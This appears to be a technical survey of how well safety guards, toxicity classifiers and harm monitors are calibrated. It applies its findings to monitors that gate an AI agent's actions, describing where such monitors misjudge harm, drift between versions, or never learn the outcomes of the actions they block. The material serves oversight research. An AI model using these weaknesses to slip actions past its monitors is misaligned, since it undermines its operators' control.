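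Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on one chatbot's responses generalise poorly to those of others. The average ECEs across the ten chatbots support this to some extent: they were about 19–20% for the three guards trained on responses from a wider range of models, and 25–32% for the Llama-Guard and Aegis guards, whose training responses came from a single family. But the ECE of WildGuard, one of those three, still varied fourfold.

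A guard can also look better calibrated than it is when a different model writes the responses it scores. On GPT-4's responses to the same attacks, all nine guards had an ECE of zero, because most of the attacks had failed and GPT-4's plain refusals were easy to classify. Similarly, a monitor tested on a cautious agent might appear well calibrated because it rarely has to score a difficult action.

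Part of the problem may be that guards judge the request when they are supposed to judge the response. When Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a single space, Llama-Guard 3's average probability of "safe" was 63% after a safe prompt and 16% after an unsafe one. An agent monitor with the same bias would give high harm scores to harmless actions whenever the user's request sounded dangerous. Context still affects an action's risk, since the same deletion can be authorised in one conversation and forbidden in another.

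### Scoring how well a label explains the text

One response to these problems is to build the score differently. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, present LLaDA-Guard, which is based on a language model that fills in hidden words. The guard hides some of the words in a message and measures how well it can predict them, once on the assumption that the message is unsafe and once on the assumption that it is safe. Its raw score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

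s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe).

The guard is meant to account for the whole message rather than rely on one alarming phrase. LLaDA-Guard turns s into a probability with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). By Bayes' rule, this probability is correct only if safe and unsafe messages are equally common, as they were in the 40,000 training examples. At any other base rate, the odds must be multiplied by the odds of the base rate. For example, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. If 1% of messages are harmful, multiplying by 1 to 99 gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%.

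On seven datasets held out from training, LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 8.75%, the lowest of 13 guards. Llama-Guard 3 was next at 9.5%, then WildGuard at 10.9%. The largest Qwen3Guard model had 13.8%. LLaDA-Guard also had the best average F1, at 84.9%.

It had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven datasets, so its lead in calibration comes from avoiding very bad results. On a set of moderation examples from OpenAI, its ECE was 16%, more than twice that of Llama-Guard 3. Lek and colleagues also ran the same trained model as an ordinary guard that predicts the verdict directly, which lowered its F1 and its ability to rank messages. They didn't compare the calibration of the two versions, so it is unclear how much of the better calibration comes from the new scoring method.

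The new method made judgments of the response depend less on the prompt. Lek and colleagues paired 250 safe responses first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. Switching to the unsafe prompt increased the share of responses classified as unsafe by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. The share barely increased for two guards that use separate instructions for prompts and responses, so this simpler remedy may also work.

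### Guards that reason before they answer

Some guards write out a chain of reasoning before their verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter guard of this kind with ResponseGuard, a smaller model that reads the text and any image once and outputs a single number. ResponseGuard was slightly better at detecting harmful responses and about 150 times faster.

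The larger difference was in the scores, 99.8% of which were at zero or one for the reasoning guard. Presumably the verdict only repeats the conclusion of the written reasoning, so its probability reflects how clear that conclusion was rather than how likely harm is.

Such scores leave an operator almost no choice of threshold. Suppose 5% of harmless responses score exactly 1. To bring false alarms down to 1%, the operator would have to let through most responses with that score, harmful and harmless alike. Na found that the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful responses it catches) when false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless responses. A cautious gate has the same problem at 0, because it can't separate the harmful actions with that score from the harmless ones.

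Averaging the guard's verdicts over several runs would probably not help much. When Na had it write new reasoning for the same input, only 2.5% of its text verdicts and 7.8% of its image verdicts changed.

ResponseGuard's scores were spread out, with an ECE of 4.3%. They were also useful for identifying the cases it was likely to get wrong. Setting aside the half of cases where it was least confident lowered its error rate from 17.2% on all cases to 5.5% on the rest. Na tested only one reasoning guard, on one family of benchmarks, so other reasoning guards may have more useful scores.

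### Estimating whether a guard's verdict is right

If a guard returns only a verdict, a separate model can estimate the probability that the verdict is correct. When the verdict is "safe", one minus that probability is a harm score. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained such models in *CorrectGuard* for services whose privacy rules prevent staff from reading, and therefore labelling, users' messages.

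They tested directly for dataset shift by training on 12 of 13 safety and security datasets, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. The best average ECE for any combination of guard and estimator was 20.6%, compared with 30.7% for assuming that the same guard was always right. These figures are for scores before any recalibration. The test was harsh because some of the datasets contain only harmful prompts and one contains only benign ones, so the share of harmful prompts could change drastically between training and testing.

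The scores were more reliable for ranking verdicts. With that best combination, a correct verdict received a higher score than an incorrect one about 78% of the time. With another combination, accepting only the highest-scoring 36% of the guard's verdicts would have reduced the error rate from roughly a third to about 10%. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend choosing thresholds from observed error rates rather than reading the scores as probabilities. Measuring those rates requires labelled cases similar to the ones the guard will handle, which their setting lacks.

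The estimators that were best at finding errors were versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 given instructions and ten examples. They judged only whether each verdict was correct and gave no probabilities. An operator can use them to send doubtful cases to a person, but cannot adjust a threshold to control how many are sent.

### What recalibration achieved

Liu and colleagues tried three ways to correct guards' scores without retraining. Their results for Llama-Guard 3 on the WildGuardMix prompts allow a comparison on the same data:

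| Correction | Data needed | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 450 labelled prompts from another dataset | 20.5% | 20.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 100 labelled examples from the same source | 20.5% | 16.4% |
| Contextual calibration | No labels | 20.5% | 15.0% |
| Batch calibration | No labels, but a batch of current prompts | 20.5% | 18.1% |

Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one fitted number, did little when the labels came from a different dataset. A temperature fitted that way left Llama-Guard 3's average ECE at 16.1% across all the prompt datasets and raised MD-Judge's average ECE on responses from 11.4% to 14.5%. A hundred labels from the same source as the evaluation data were more useful than 450 from the other dataset. This also held for the two older Llama-Guard models.

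Contextual calibration appears to be the best option in the table, and it needs no labels. It divides the probability of each verdict by the probability the guard gives that verdict for an input without content, such as a space, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The input without content therefore always gets a corrected harm score of 50%. WildGuard gives "safe" a probability of 99.5% for a space, so the correction multiplies its odds of harm by 199, which raises a harm score of 1% to about 67%.

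A correction like that improves calibration when harm is common and worsens it when harm is rare. Two of the seven prompt datasets contain only harmful prompts, and on those, contextual calibration cut WildGuard's ECE to 0.2% or less. ToxicChat, a set of prompts from a public chatbot demonstration, is closer to ordinary use, and about 13% of its prompts are toxic. On that set, ECE rose from 19.8% to 39.0% for WildGuard and from 14.5% to 21.7% for Llama-Guard 3. If perhaps one in a hundred of an agent's actions is harmful, 50% is too high a score for an action that contains no evidence either way.

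Batch calibration has a related flaw. It divides the guard's probabilities by their averages over a batch of current inputs, so the corrected score of a typical input is again near 50%. If the average harm score rises to 90% during an attack, the method divides the odds of harm by nine, as if the increase were bias in the guard. This would lower the scores when more of the inputs were harmful.

The largest improvements came from tests without distribution shift. One fitted temperature reduced ResponseGuard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%, but Na doesn't report how that temperature performed on a different kind of traffic. In *NEXUS*, the safety layer for agents' plans, Platt scaling fitted on 60 labelled plans cut the ECE from 8.5% to 1.3%, and isotonic regression reached 1.2%.

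The *NEXUS* result is the most relevant of these to an action gate because it concerns proposed actions, but the test was easy. The 128 test plans came from the same nine templates as the calibration plans, and 103 of them were unsafe, so the test provides almost no information about rare harm. The stated sizes of the training, validation and test sets add up to 491 plans, but the benchmark has only 428, which suggests that some plans were used more than once. *NEXUS* tests detection but not calibration on R-Judge, an outside benchmark of agent records.

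Even on its own test plans, the well-calibrated score by itself caught only 39 of the 103 unsafe plans, whereas the system's fixed rules caught 97. The score was more useful for choosing between blocking a plan and asking the user to confirm it.

### A guard retrained on live traffic

A service can also retrain the guard whenever its traffic changes. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has done this since April 2026 for a guard sold by the security company Sangfor.

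The system finds unfamiliar subjects without labels by measuring how far each conversation is from its nearest neighbours in the guard's training data. It keeps conversations that are farther from their neighbours than 99% of the training examples are from theirs, and groups similar ones. Once a group has at least 30 members, staff decide whether it represents a new kind of harm. They also report new attack techniques. After staff confirm a threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful, and the system retrains the guard on a selection of these, along with the examples kept from earlier rounds.

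The paper covers six such rounds. The original guard's F1 on the six threats ranged from 22% to 84%, and the final version's ranged from 96% to 99%. Training on other threats was not always enough to handle a new one. F1 on prompts disguised in mathematical notation rose only from 58% to 69% over five rounds, then reached 97% after the guard trained on that technique.

Each update took 16 to 24 hours from confirmation, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. The system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models could not write good training examples. A threat still gets through until someone notices and confirms it, and the update times do not include those hours.

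Recalibration alone would not have been enough to fix the original guard's errors, which differed by kind of prompt. The guard caught only 43% of harmful prompts about gambling and wrongly flagged 18% of benign ones. On role-play, it caught 97% of harmful prompts but also flagged 67% of benign ones. Raising all harm scores or lowering the threshold would have caught more of the harmful gambling prompts but blocked even more harmless role-play. A correction would have had to treat the two kinds of prompt differently, which would have required labels for each.

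Ming and colleagues report F1 and error rates, not calibration, and retraining may well have changed the harm rate that a given score corresponds to. Half the new examples are harmful, probably a far higher share than in live traffic. The system also keeps every example that the old guard got wrong or was unsure about and discards many easy ones. In two rounds it added a training stage that penalises missed harm more than false alarms. To read the guard's scores as probabilities, an operator would therefore need fresh labels from live traffic for each version, or about every two weeks at the pace of these six rounds.

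## Perspective API toxicity scores and the harm rates estimated from them

Perspective API is a free online service that scores how toxic a piece of text is, from 0 to 1. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 and defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Like a guard model, Perspective scores text rather than actions. But people have used its scores for nearly ten years, so there is unusually good evidence of how the scores changed and of what goes wrong when people estimate harm from them.

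According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), The New York Times, Vox Media and OpenWeb built Perspective into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Developers of language models used it to remove toxic text from training data and to grade their models' output. Users chose their own thresholds. Researchers commonly counted text as toxic if it scored above 0.5, but some used 0.7 or 0.75.

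Perspective API ends on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool and says it will not directly help users move to another one.

### Scores that changed without notice

RealToxicityPrompts is a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web, which researchers use to test whether language models continue a text in a toxic way. It contains 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the score range, based on the scores Perspective gave in 2020, and each sentence is split into a prompt and a continuation. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the same text with Perspective in February 2023. This time, about 5,200 sentences scored in the top quarter of the range and about 48,600 in the bottom quarter.

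The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper's text gives it as 49%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

The text was identical, so the model must have changed. Jigsaw retrained it from time to time but gave users no version numbers. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group, where it said it could not announce them all.

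A gate that blocked everything above 0.5 would therefore have blocked about half as many of the same prompts in 2023 as in 2020. An operator who watched only the distribution of scores could have wrongly concluded that users were writing less toxic prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. The operator of an action gate could do the same with a few hundred stored actions, without labeling them. A shift in the control scores would mean that the monitor has changed, while a shift in the live scores alone would mean that the agent's actions have changed.

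The updates also changed how language models ranked. HELM, a public benchmark, had used Perspective to score the output of 37 of them. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored that output in April 2023, about six months after HELM launched, one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd by share of text scored as toxic. Older entries had kept their original scores, which made them look worse than newer entries scored by a more lenient version of Perspective.

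Wu and Resnick (2024) report in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* that Perspective began giving many comments much lower scores in May 2022. They already had human labels for about 3,500 comments from August 2021, so they could compare both versions on the same comments. With either version, the share of toxic comments at a given score was lower than the score, but the gap was smaller with the new version. A comment with a score of 0.5 was therefore more likely to be toxic after the update. A site that kept its threshold at 0.5 would have become more permissive because the scores had become more accurate.

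### The research that depended on the scores

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers tested it as a classifier in 83 of them. They used it as an instrument in another 140, to measure toxicity in online discussions (50 papers), filter training data (29) or evaluate language models (61). The other 18 papers were critiques.

Some of the problems were easy for users to miss. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from the published documentation, so an insult at the end of a long comment had no effect on the score. It also gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Other problems came from using the score to measure something other than toxicity. On tweets by members of the US Congress, no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33 for detecting political incivility as judged by human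 coders.

Researchers also trained classifiers on labels from Perspective and then graded them against Perspective, so a classifier scored higher if it copied Perspective's mistakes. The same problem would arise if an operator tested a monitor on labels taken from the monitor's own verdicts.

Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to rescore old text with it or find out which version produced a published result. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million pieces of text as a fixed record. They want future tools to have citable versions. They also point out that OpenAI's moderation service has the same weakness as Perspective, because users reach it through a name that always refers to the latest model.

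### Whose judgement the score should match

To say that a toxicity score is calibrated, someone has to decide which comments are toxic. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments on a scale from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic". A comment counted as toxic if its median rating was "Moderately toxic" or higher. Their accuracy figures imply these shares:

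| Perspective score | Share of comments that were toxic |
|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 2% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 7% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 15% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 24% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 37% |
| 0.9–1 | 51% |

Raters judged only about half of the comments that Perspective scored as at least 90% likely to be toxic to actually be toxic (the paper's introduction gives 50%, and one caption gives 45%). The scores still ranked comments in roughly the right order, since the share rated toxic rises from one score band to the next. But a site that read the scores as probabilities would have greatly overestimated how many of its comments were toxic.

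Profanity explains part of the gap. Kumar and colleagues examined 100 of the comments whose toxicity Perspective overrated most and found that 82% contained profanity the raters didn't mind. One, a profane compliment, scored 0.83 although all five raters found it harmless.

On 85% of comments, the five raters also disagreed with each other. Some of this disagreement was associated with the raters' backgrounds. With other traits held constant, the odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people as for others, 1.84 times as high for people to whom religion was very important as for those to whom it was not, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content. If a score of 20% is calibrated for people who are not LGBTQ+, it would be too low for LGBTQ+ people, whose probability of rating the comment as toxic would be about 29% (odds of 0.25 × 1.64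 = 0.41).

The cut-off affects the measured harm rate even more. In this dataset, 47% of comments had a median rating of at least "Slightly toxic", but only 8% had a median of "Very toxic" or higher. An operator who switched from the first cut-off to the second would reduce the measured harm rate nearly sixfold without any change in the comments.

How ratings are combined also matters. If each reader independently has a 10% chance of finding a comment toxic, the chance that at least three of five do is only 0.9%. A score of 10% that correctly forecasts one reader's reaction would therefore be more than ten times too high as a forecast of the majority verdict.

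A majority vote gives every comment a single label, so a site can set one threshold and check it, but the majority can outvote the people whom abuse targets most often. Kumar and colleagues tested whether a separate threshold for each person could better predict which comments that person would want to see. Average accuracy was 37% with one shared threshold and 68% with personal thresholds. Separate thresholds for demographic groups helped much less, with gains of at most about a fifth, because people within a group also differ. Hartmann and colleagues would instead make the score reflect how many people agree, which would at least show which comments are contested.

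Some harms from an agent are easier to establish than toxicity. For example, anyone can check whether a deleted branch held unmerged work. Other harms, like toxicity, depend on who is judging. The user who asked for a cleanup, a colleague who lost an experiment and an administrator who enforces company policy may disagree about whether a deletion was harmful. A monitor's calibration figure therefore depends on which of them supplied the labels.

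### From a labelled sample to a harm rate

Wu and Resnick developed Calibrate-Extrapolate for researchers who want to know how common something is in a large collection of text but can afford to label only a little of it. It starts with a calibration phase on a base dataset:

1. Run the classifier on every item and record the distribution of scores.
2. Draw a sample at random within each band of scores, taking a larger share from bands that are rare.
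3. Have people label the sample.
4. Fit a calibration curve from scores to the observed frequency of harm, for example by Platt scaling.
5. Apply the curve to every score in the base dataset. The average of the results is the estimated harm rate.

Taking extra items with high scores distorts the distribution of scores among the harmful items in the sample, but it does not distort the curve, because only the score affects which items people label. Wu and Resnick therefore use the curve and the scores of the whole base dataset to calculate the class-conditional densities, which are the distributions of scores among harmful items and among harmless items.

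The extrapolation phase estimates the harm rate in a new dataset that has scores but no labels. This is possible only if some relationship between scores and labels stays the same as in the labeled data, and there are two main candidates for that relationship.

If the calibration curve stays the same, a score of 0.5 still corresponds to the same chance of harm. The researcher applies the old curve to the new scores and averages the results.

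If the class-conditional densities stay the same, harmful and harmless items each get the same distribution of scores as before, and only their proportions have changed. The researcher tries every harm rate from 0 to 100%, mixes the two densities in that proportion, and keeps the rate whose mixture best matches the new scores.

### Why the two assumptions give different answers

A monitor with only two ratings shows the difference. Suppose that 10% of an agent's actions are harmful, and that the monitor rates 80% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones as "high" and the rest as "low". It then rates 17% of all actions "high", and 47% of those are harmful, compared with 2.4% of the actions rated "low". Some months later, the monitor rates 31% of actions "high", and nobody has labelled any of them.

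With the old calibration curve, the estimated harm rate is 0.31 × 47% + 0.69 × 2.4%, or about 16%. With the old densities, the harm rate p must satisfy

0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.31,

which gives p = 30%.

With the curve, the estimated harm rate changes less than the share of "high" ratings because "high" is weak evidence of harm. Moving one action from "low" to "high" raises its estimated chance of harm by only 45 percentage points, so a 14-point rise in the share of "high" ratings becomes a rise of about 6 points in the harm rate. With the densities, the estimated harm rate changes more than the share of "high" ratings because replacing a harmless action with a harmful one raises the expected number of "high" ratings by only 0.7. It therefore takes a 20-point rise in the harm rate to explain the same 14-point rise in "high" ratings.

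Either estimate can be right, depending on what changed. If an attacker hijacks some of the agent's sessions and makes it propose more of the same harmful actions as before, the densities stay the same and harm has risen to 30%. The estimate from the curve then misses about two thirds of the rise. If the agent instead starts a new project with more actions that the monitor rates "high", and 47% of them are harmful as before, the curve stays the same and harm is 16%. The estimate from the densities is then nearly twice the true rate.

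Estimates from the curve always fall between 2.4% and 47%, whereas the estimate from the densities reaches 100% when the monitor rates 80% of actions "high" and zero when it rates 10% "high".

A better monitor brings the estimates closer together. With two ratings, the rise estimated from the curve divided by the rise estimated from the densities equals the squared correlation between rating and harm, which is about 0.31 here. For a perfect monitor it would be 1. Wu and Resnick found the same pattern in simulations with continuous scores:

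| What really stayed the same | Classifier | Old harm rate | New harm rate | Estimate from the curve | Estimate from the densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densities | Strong | 20.0% | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Densities | Weak | 20.0% | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Curve | Strong | 23.1% | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Curve | Weak | 31.2% | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

Even the weak classifier gave an estimate within a percentage point of the truth when the assumption was right. But under the wrong assumption, it missed almost all of a threefold rise in one case, and in another it estimated a harm rate near 100% when the true rate had risen by about two points.

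### Toxic comments on three platforms

Wu and Resnick applied the method to comments on news stories in 2022. For each story, they took the same number of comments from YouTube, Twitter/X and Reddit, so that a controversial story would not count for more on one platform than another. The calibration samples had about 1,150 comments per platform. Five crowdworkers labelled each comment, and Wu and Resnick used the majority label. They estimated that 12.93% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter/X and 7.75% on Reddit.

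These figures look precise because the sampling uncertainty was small, but the choice between curve and densities changed them much more. Late in the year, Twitter/X was more toxic than Reddit according to the curve and less toxic according to the densities. Adding up the raw scores as if they were probabilities gave estimates far too high for all three platforms.

The calibration curves differed between platforms too. A comment with a score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic if it came from YouTube.

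How harm arises can help in choosing an assumption. Wu and Resnick suggest that the densities are more likely to stay stable when the label causes the features, as when a disease causes symptoms. When the features cause the label, as when readers react to the words of a comment, a stable curve is the more natural assumption. The curve can still change if the mix of comments at a given score changes, for example if profane compliments become more common.

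The May 2022 update to Perspective provided a rough test of the two assumptions, because toxicity on the platforms probably didn't change suddenly that month. Estimates that assumed a stable calibration curve stayed about the same, whereas estimates that assumed stable densities fell sharply, which suggests that the stable curve was the better assumption for this task. Wu and Resnick also propose running two independent classifiers and preferring the assumption under which their estimates agree. The most direct check is to label a second sample from the new data and see whether the curve or the densities stayed the same.

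### Correcting scores for a new base rate

If the class-conditional densities hold and the new base rate is known, an operator can correct each score without further labels. Write f₁(s) for the density of score s among harmful actions, f₀(s) for its density among harmless ones, and π for the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm at score s are

P(harm | s) / P(harmless | s) = [f₁(s) / f₀(s)] × [π / (1 − π)].

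Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of harm at s = log [f₁(s) / f₀(s)] + log-odds of π.

When the base rate changes from π to π′, only the last term changes. The correction therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds of every calibrated score:

new log-odds = old log-odds + (log-odds of π′ − log-odds of π).

If the share of harmful actions rises from 1% to 5%, its log-odds rise from −4.60 to −2.94. Every score therefore gains 1.65 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of harm by 99/19, or about 5.2. A calibrated score of 2% goes from log-odds of −3.89 to −2.24, a probability of about 9.6%. A gate that should block actions above a 1% risk would have to lower its threshold on the old scores to about 0.19%.

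Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, use this correction for medical classifiers, where the disease is often more common in the training data than among real patients. They stress that the original score must be a meaningful probability. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) also calls for calibrating classifiers first.

Perspective would not have met that condition. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised its scores on a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic. If the scores were calibrated there and only the base rate differed elsewhere, the odds they imply would be too high by the same factor in every band of scores. But in the data of Kumar and colleagues, if each band's midpoint is used as its score, the odds were too high by a factor of about 2.6 in the lowest band, 5 between 0.5 and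 0.6, and 18 in the highest. No single adjustment for the base rate can correct all three, so a site would have needed to refit the whole curve using its own labels.

The operator also has to estimate the new base rate. Doing this from unlabelled scores relies on the same assumption about the densities as the correction does, so an error in that assumption affects both steps. In the example with two ratings, suppose the curve had stayed the same. The operator would wrongly conclude that the base rate had risen from 10% to 30%, and would then raise the probability of harm for a "high" rating from 47% to 77%, when it should have stayed at 47%.

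### Comments that moderators have already removed

The Reddit data excluded comments that users had deleted or moderators had removed, so the estimate of 7.75% covers only the comments that remained. This makes it closer to an accepted harm rate than to a base rate for everything people wrote. Comments that YouTube or Twitter/X had removed before the researchers collected their data are presumably missing too.

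Moderation makes the toxicity rates of different platforms hard to compare. Suppose users of one platform post 10,000 comments, of which 1,500 are toxic, and moderators remove half of the toxic ones and 1% of the others. Of the comments that remain, 8.2% are toxic. On another platform, users post 1,000 toxic comments out of 10,000 and nobody removes any, so the measured rate is 10%. The second platform looks worse even though its users wrote fewer toxic comments. The measured rates are right for a reader who wants to know what the page will be like, but wrong for a researcher who studies how people behave on each platform.

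Moderation can also distort the calibration curve, because human moderators read the comments and their decisions depend on more than the score. Removing comments by score alone would not have this effect. Suppose 300 of 1,000 comments with a score of 0.5 are toxic and moderators remove half of the toxic ones. The toxic share at that score falls from 30% to about 18% (150 of 850). A site that fitted its curve to the remaining comments and used it to screen unmoderated ones would underestimate their risk. The curve would also drift whenever the moderators became stricter or fell behind.

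A site that keeps its removed comments can label a sample and estimate the harm rate before moderation, because people can still judge a removed comment, unlike an action that never ran.

### Sampling what people see

Large platforms can avoid extrapolating from a classifier by regularly labelling a new sample. Meta measures prevalence, the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Facebook (2019) explains that the company samples content as people see it and has the sample labelled, so a post's chance of being sampled is proportional to its views. The sample does not depend on what the company's classifiers flagged, so it can include posts they missed and posts that people saw before the company removed them.

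Measures based on detections can't show how much harm went undetected. Facebook (2021) reports that, of the hate speech it removed, the company found more than 97% before any user reported it, but acknowledges that this figure doesn't show how much the company missed. If the amount of undetected hate speech doubled and no one reported it, the figure would stay the same.

Prevalence, which weights each item by how many people saw it, is the closest equivalent in content moderation to an accepted harm rate. For an agent, an operator could sample from the actions that ran and weight each one by the damage it could have done.

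A change in prevalence can have several causes. Meta gives the following explanations for recent changes in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026):

| Content and period | Before | After | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent and graphic content on Facebook, late 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
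| Violent and graphic content on Facebook, first half of 2026 | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |
| Nudity and sexual activity on Instagram, late 2025 | 0.06–0.07% | 0.09–0.11% | New training and workflows for the people who label samples |
| Nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, first half of 2026 | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% | Language models that closed gaps in enforcement |

The Instagram figure rose by about half because the labellers changed how they applied the rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) describes a similar rise for violent content on Facebook after better training. Sampling independently of the classifier protects the estimate from classifier drift but not from label drift.

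The last row may have a similar problem. In March 2026, Meta announced that its next reports would reflect the use of AI to measure prevalence. If the company used language models both to enforce the rules and to label the sample, part of the fall could have come from the labels. Models that make the same mistakes would also label as harmless some of the harmful content that enforcement missed.

Pinterest has published a more detailed method in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). A random sample contains very few violations when they are rare, so each day Pinterest's system draws a sample in which posts with many views and high risk scores from a classifier are more likely to appear. It then weights each sampled post by the inverse of its chance of selection, which cancels the preference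 for risky posts.

As a simplified example, suppose 1,000 of 100,000 views have a high score and 99,000 have a low one. The company labels 500 views from each group and finds 200 violations in the high group and one in the low group. Each labelled view represents two views in the high group and 198 in the low group, so the estimate is 400 + 198 = 598 violations, or about 0.6% of views. A simple random sample of 1,000 views would have contained only about six violations.

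If the classifier gets worse and more violations land in the low group, the estimate remains correct on average but becomes less precise, because each violation found there counts as 198. Dobi and colleagues report that score drift mostly widens the confidence intervals rather than biasing the estimate. Over a year of daily runs at Pinterest, the method increased the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. When they replace the classifier, they run the old and new versions side by side and check that the estimates agree.

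A language model labels Pinterest's samples, and people check some of its labels. Dobi and colleagues describe a standard correction for its mistakes. If it flags a share r of violations and a share f of harmless posts, then

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f).

This is the same calculation as the fixed-density estimate in the two-rating example, so it also assumes that r and f stay the same. When violations are rare, small errors in f change the estimate a lot. If the model flags 1% of views, catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless posts, the true prevalence is about 0.56%. If it wrongly flags 0.9% instead, the true prevalence is 0.11%. Pinterest usually reports the uncorrected figure and has people check the model's error rates over time.

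## Hospital laboratory alerts that hide the outcomes of what they stop

A hospital that uses a model to discourage unnecessary tests loses some of the results it needs to check the model, because a test that no doctor orders produces no result. Action gates have the same problem with the actions they block, whereas a moderator can still reread a comment after removing it.

### Selective labels

Outcomes are selective labels when an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as an example. The court learns whether a defendant would come back for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant before trial. Researchers therefore can't test a model's predictions of missed hearings on defendants who were refused bail.

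Those defendants differ from the rest, partly for reasons missing from the data, such as behavior a judge may have noticed in court. If two defendants have identical files and the judge released only one, that one was probably safer. A model can therefore be right about released defendants and too optimistic about detained ones.

Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between judges. Suppose cases are assigned to judges at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants while a strict one releases 70 of 100. The researcher takes the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are known, and removes the 20 that the model rates as riskiest. If fewer of the remaining 70 missed their hearings than did the 70 released by the strict judge, the model chose better at the same release rate. The method doesn't require guessing any outcomes,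 but it can't evaluate a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge.

Correcting for selection is harder without such differences. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) gives two standard conditions. Among cases with the same features, the decision must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of getting a label, a condition called overlap. A gate with a fixed threshold violates overlap because an action that scores above the threshold never runs, so it never gets a label.

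### Five ways to lose outcomes

In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates in the Presence of Label Selection*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated 10,000 patients and a model whose scores equaled each patient's true risk, so it was perfectly calibrated. They hid some of the outcomes in five ways and evaluated the model on the rest. They measured discrimination mainly by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Precision is the share of cases scored above 50% that are positive.

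| Outcomes that remain | AUROC | Precision | Calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.84 | 0.75 | Correct |
| A random half | 0.84 | 0.75 | Correct |
| Mostly hard cases, with scores near 50% | 0.68 | 0.63 | Correct |
| Mostly easy cases, with scores far from 50% | 0.91 | 0.85 | Correct |
| All negative cases and half of the positive ones | 0.84 | 0.61 | Model seems to overstate risk |
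| All positive cases and half of the negative ones | 0.84 | 0.86 | Model seems to understate risk |

Selecting hard or easy cases changes the AUROC because it changes which pairs of cases the model has to rank. A patient with a 90% risk is easy to rank above one with a 10% risk, but if only patients between 40% and 60% remain, even a model with exactly correct risk estimates will often rank a patient who is ill below one who is not. The calibration curve stays correct because patients with the same score are equally likely to remain whether or not they are ill.

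Selecting patients by outcome has the opposite effect. Removing a random half of the positive cases does not change how the scores of the remaining ones are distributed, so the AUROC stays the same. But it halves the odds of a positive outcome at every score. Only a third of the remaining patients with a score of 50% are ill, so a perfectly calibrated model appears to overestimate risk. Recalibrating it on these patients would make its scores too low for the full patient population.

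Corbin and colleagues conclude that selection on observed features does not bias calibration estimates. In their simulation, however, the model used every feature correctly. A real model may give the same score to patients whose risks differ, a problem called grouping loss. Its calibration curve would then change if doctors tested one kind of patient more often.

### An alert that looks worse because it works

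Corbin and colleagues then trained models to predict whether three common blood tests would give an abnormal result. The tests were haematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells), troponin I (a protein released by damaged heart muscle) and sodium. They used 60,000 tests of each kind, ordered at Stanford's hospitals and clinics from 2015 to 2020, and set aside the 10,000 from 2020 for evaluation.

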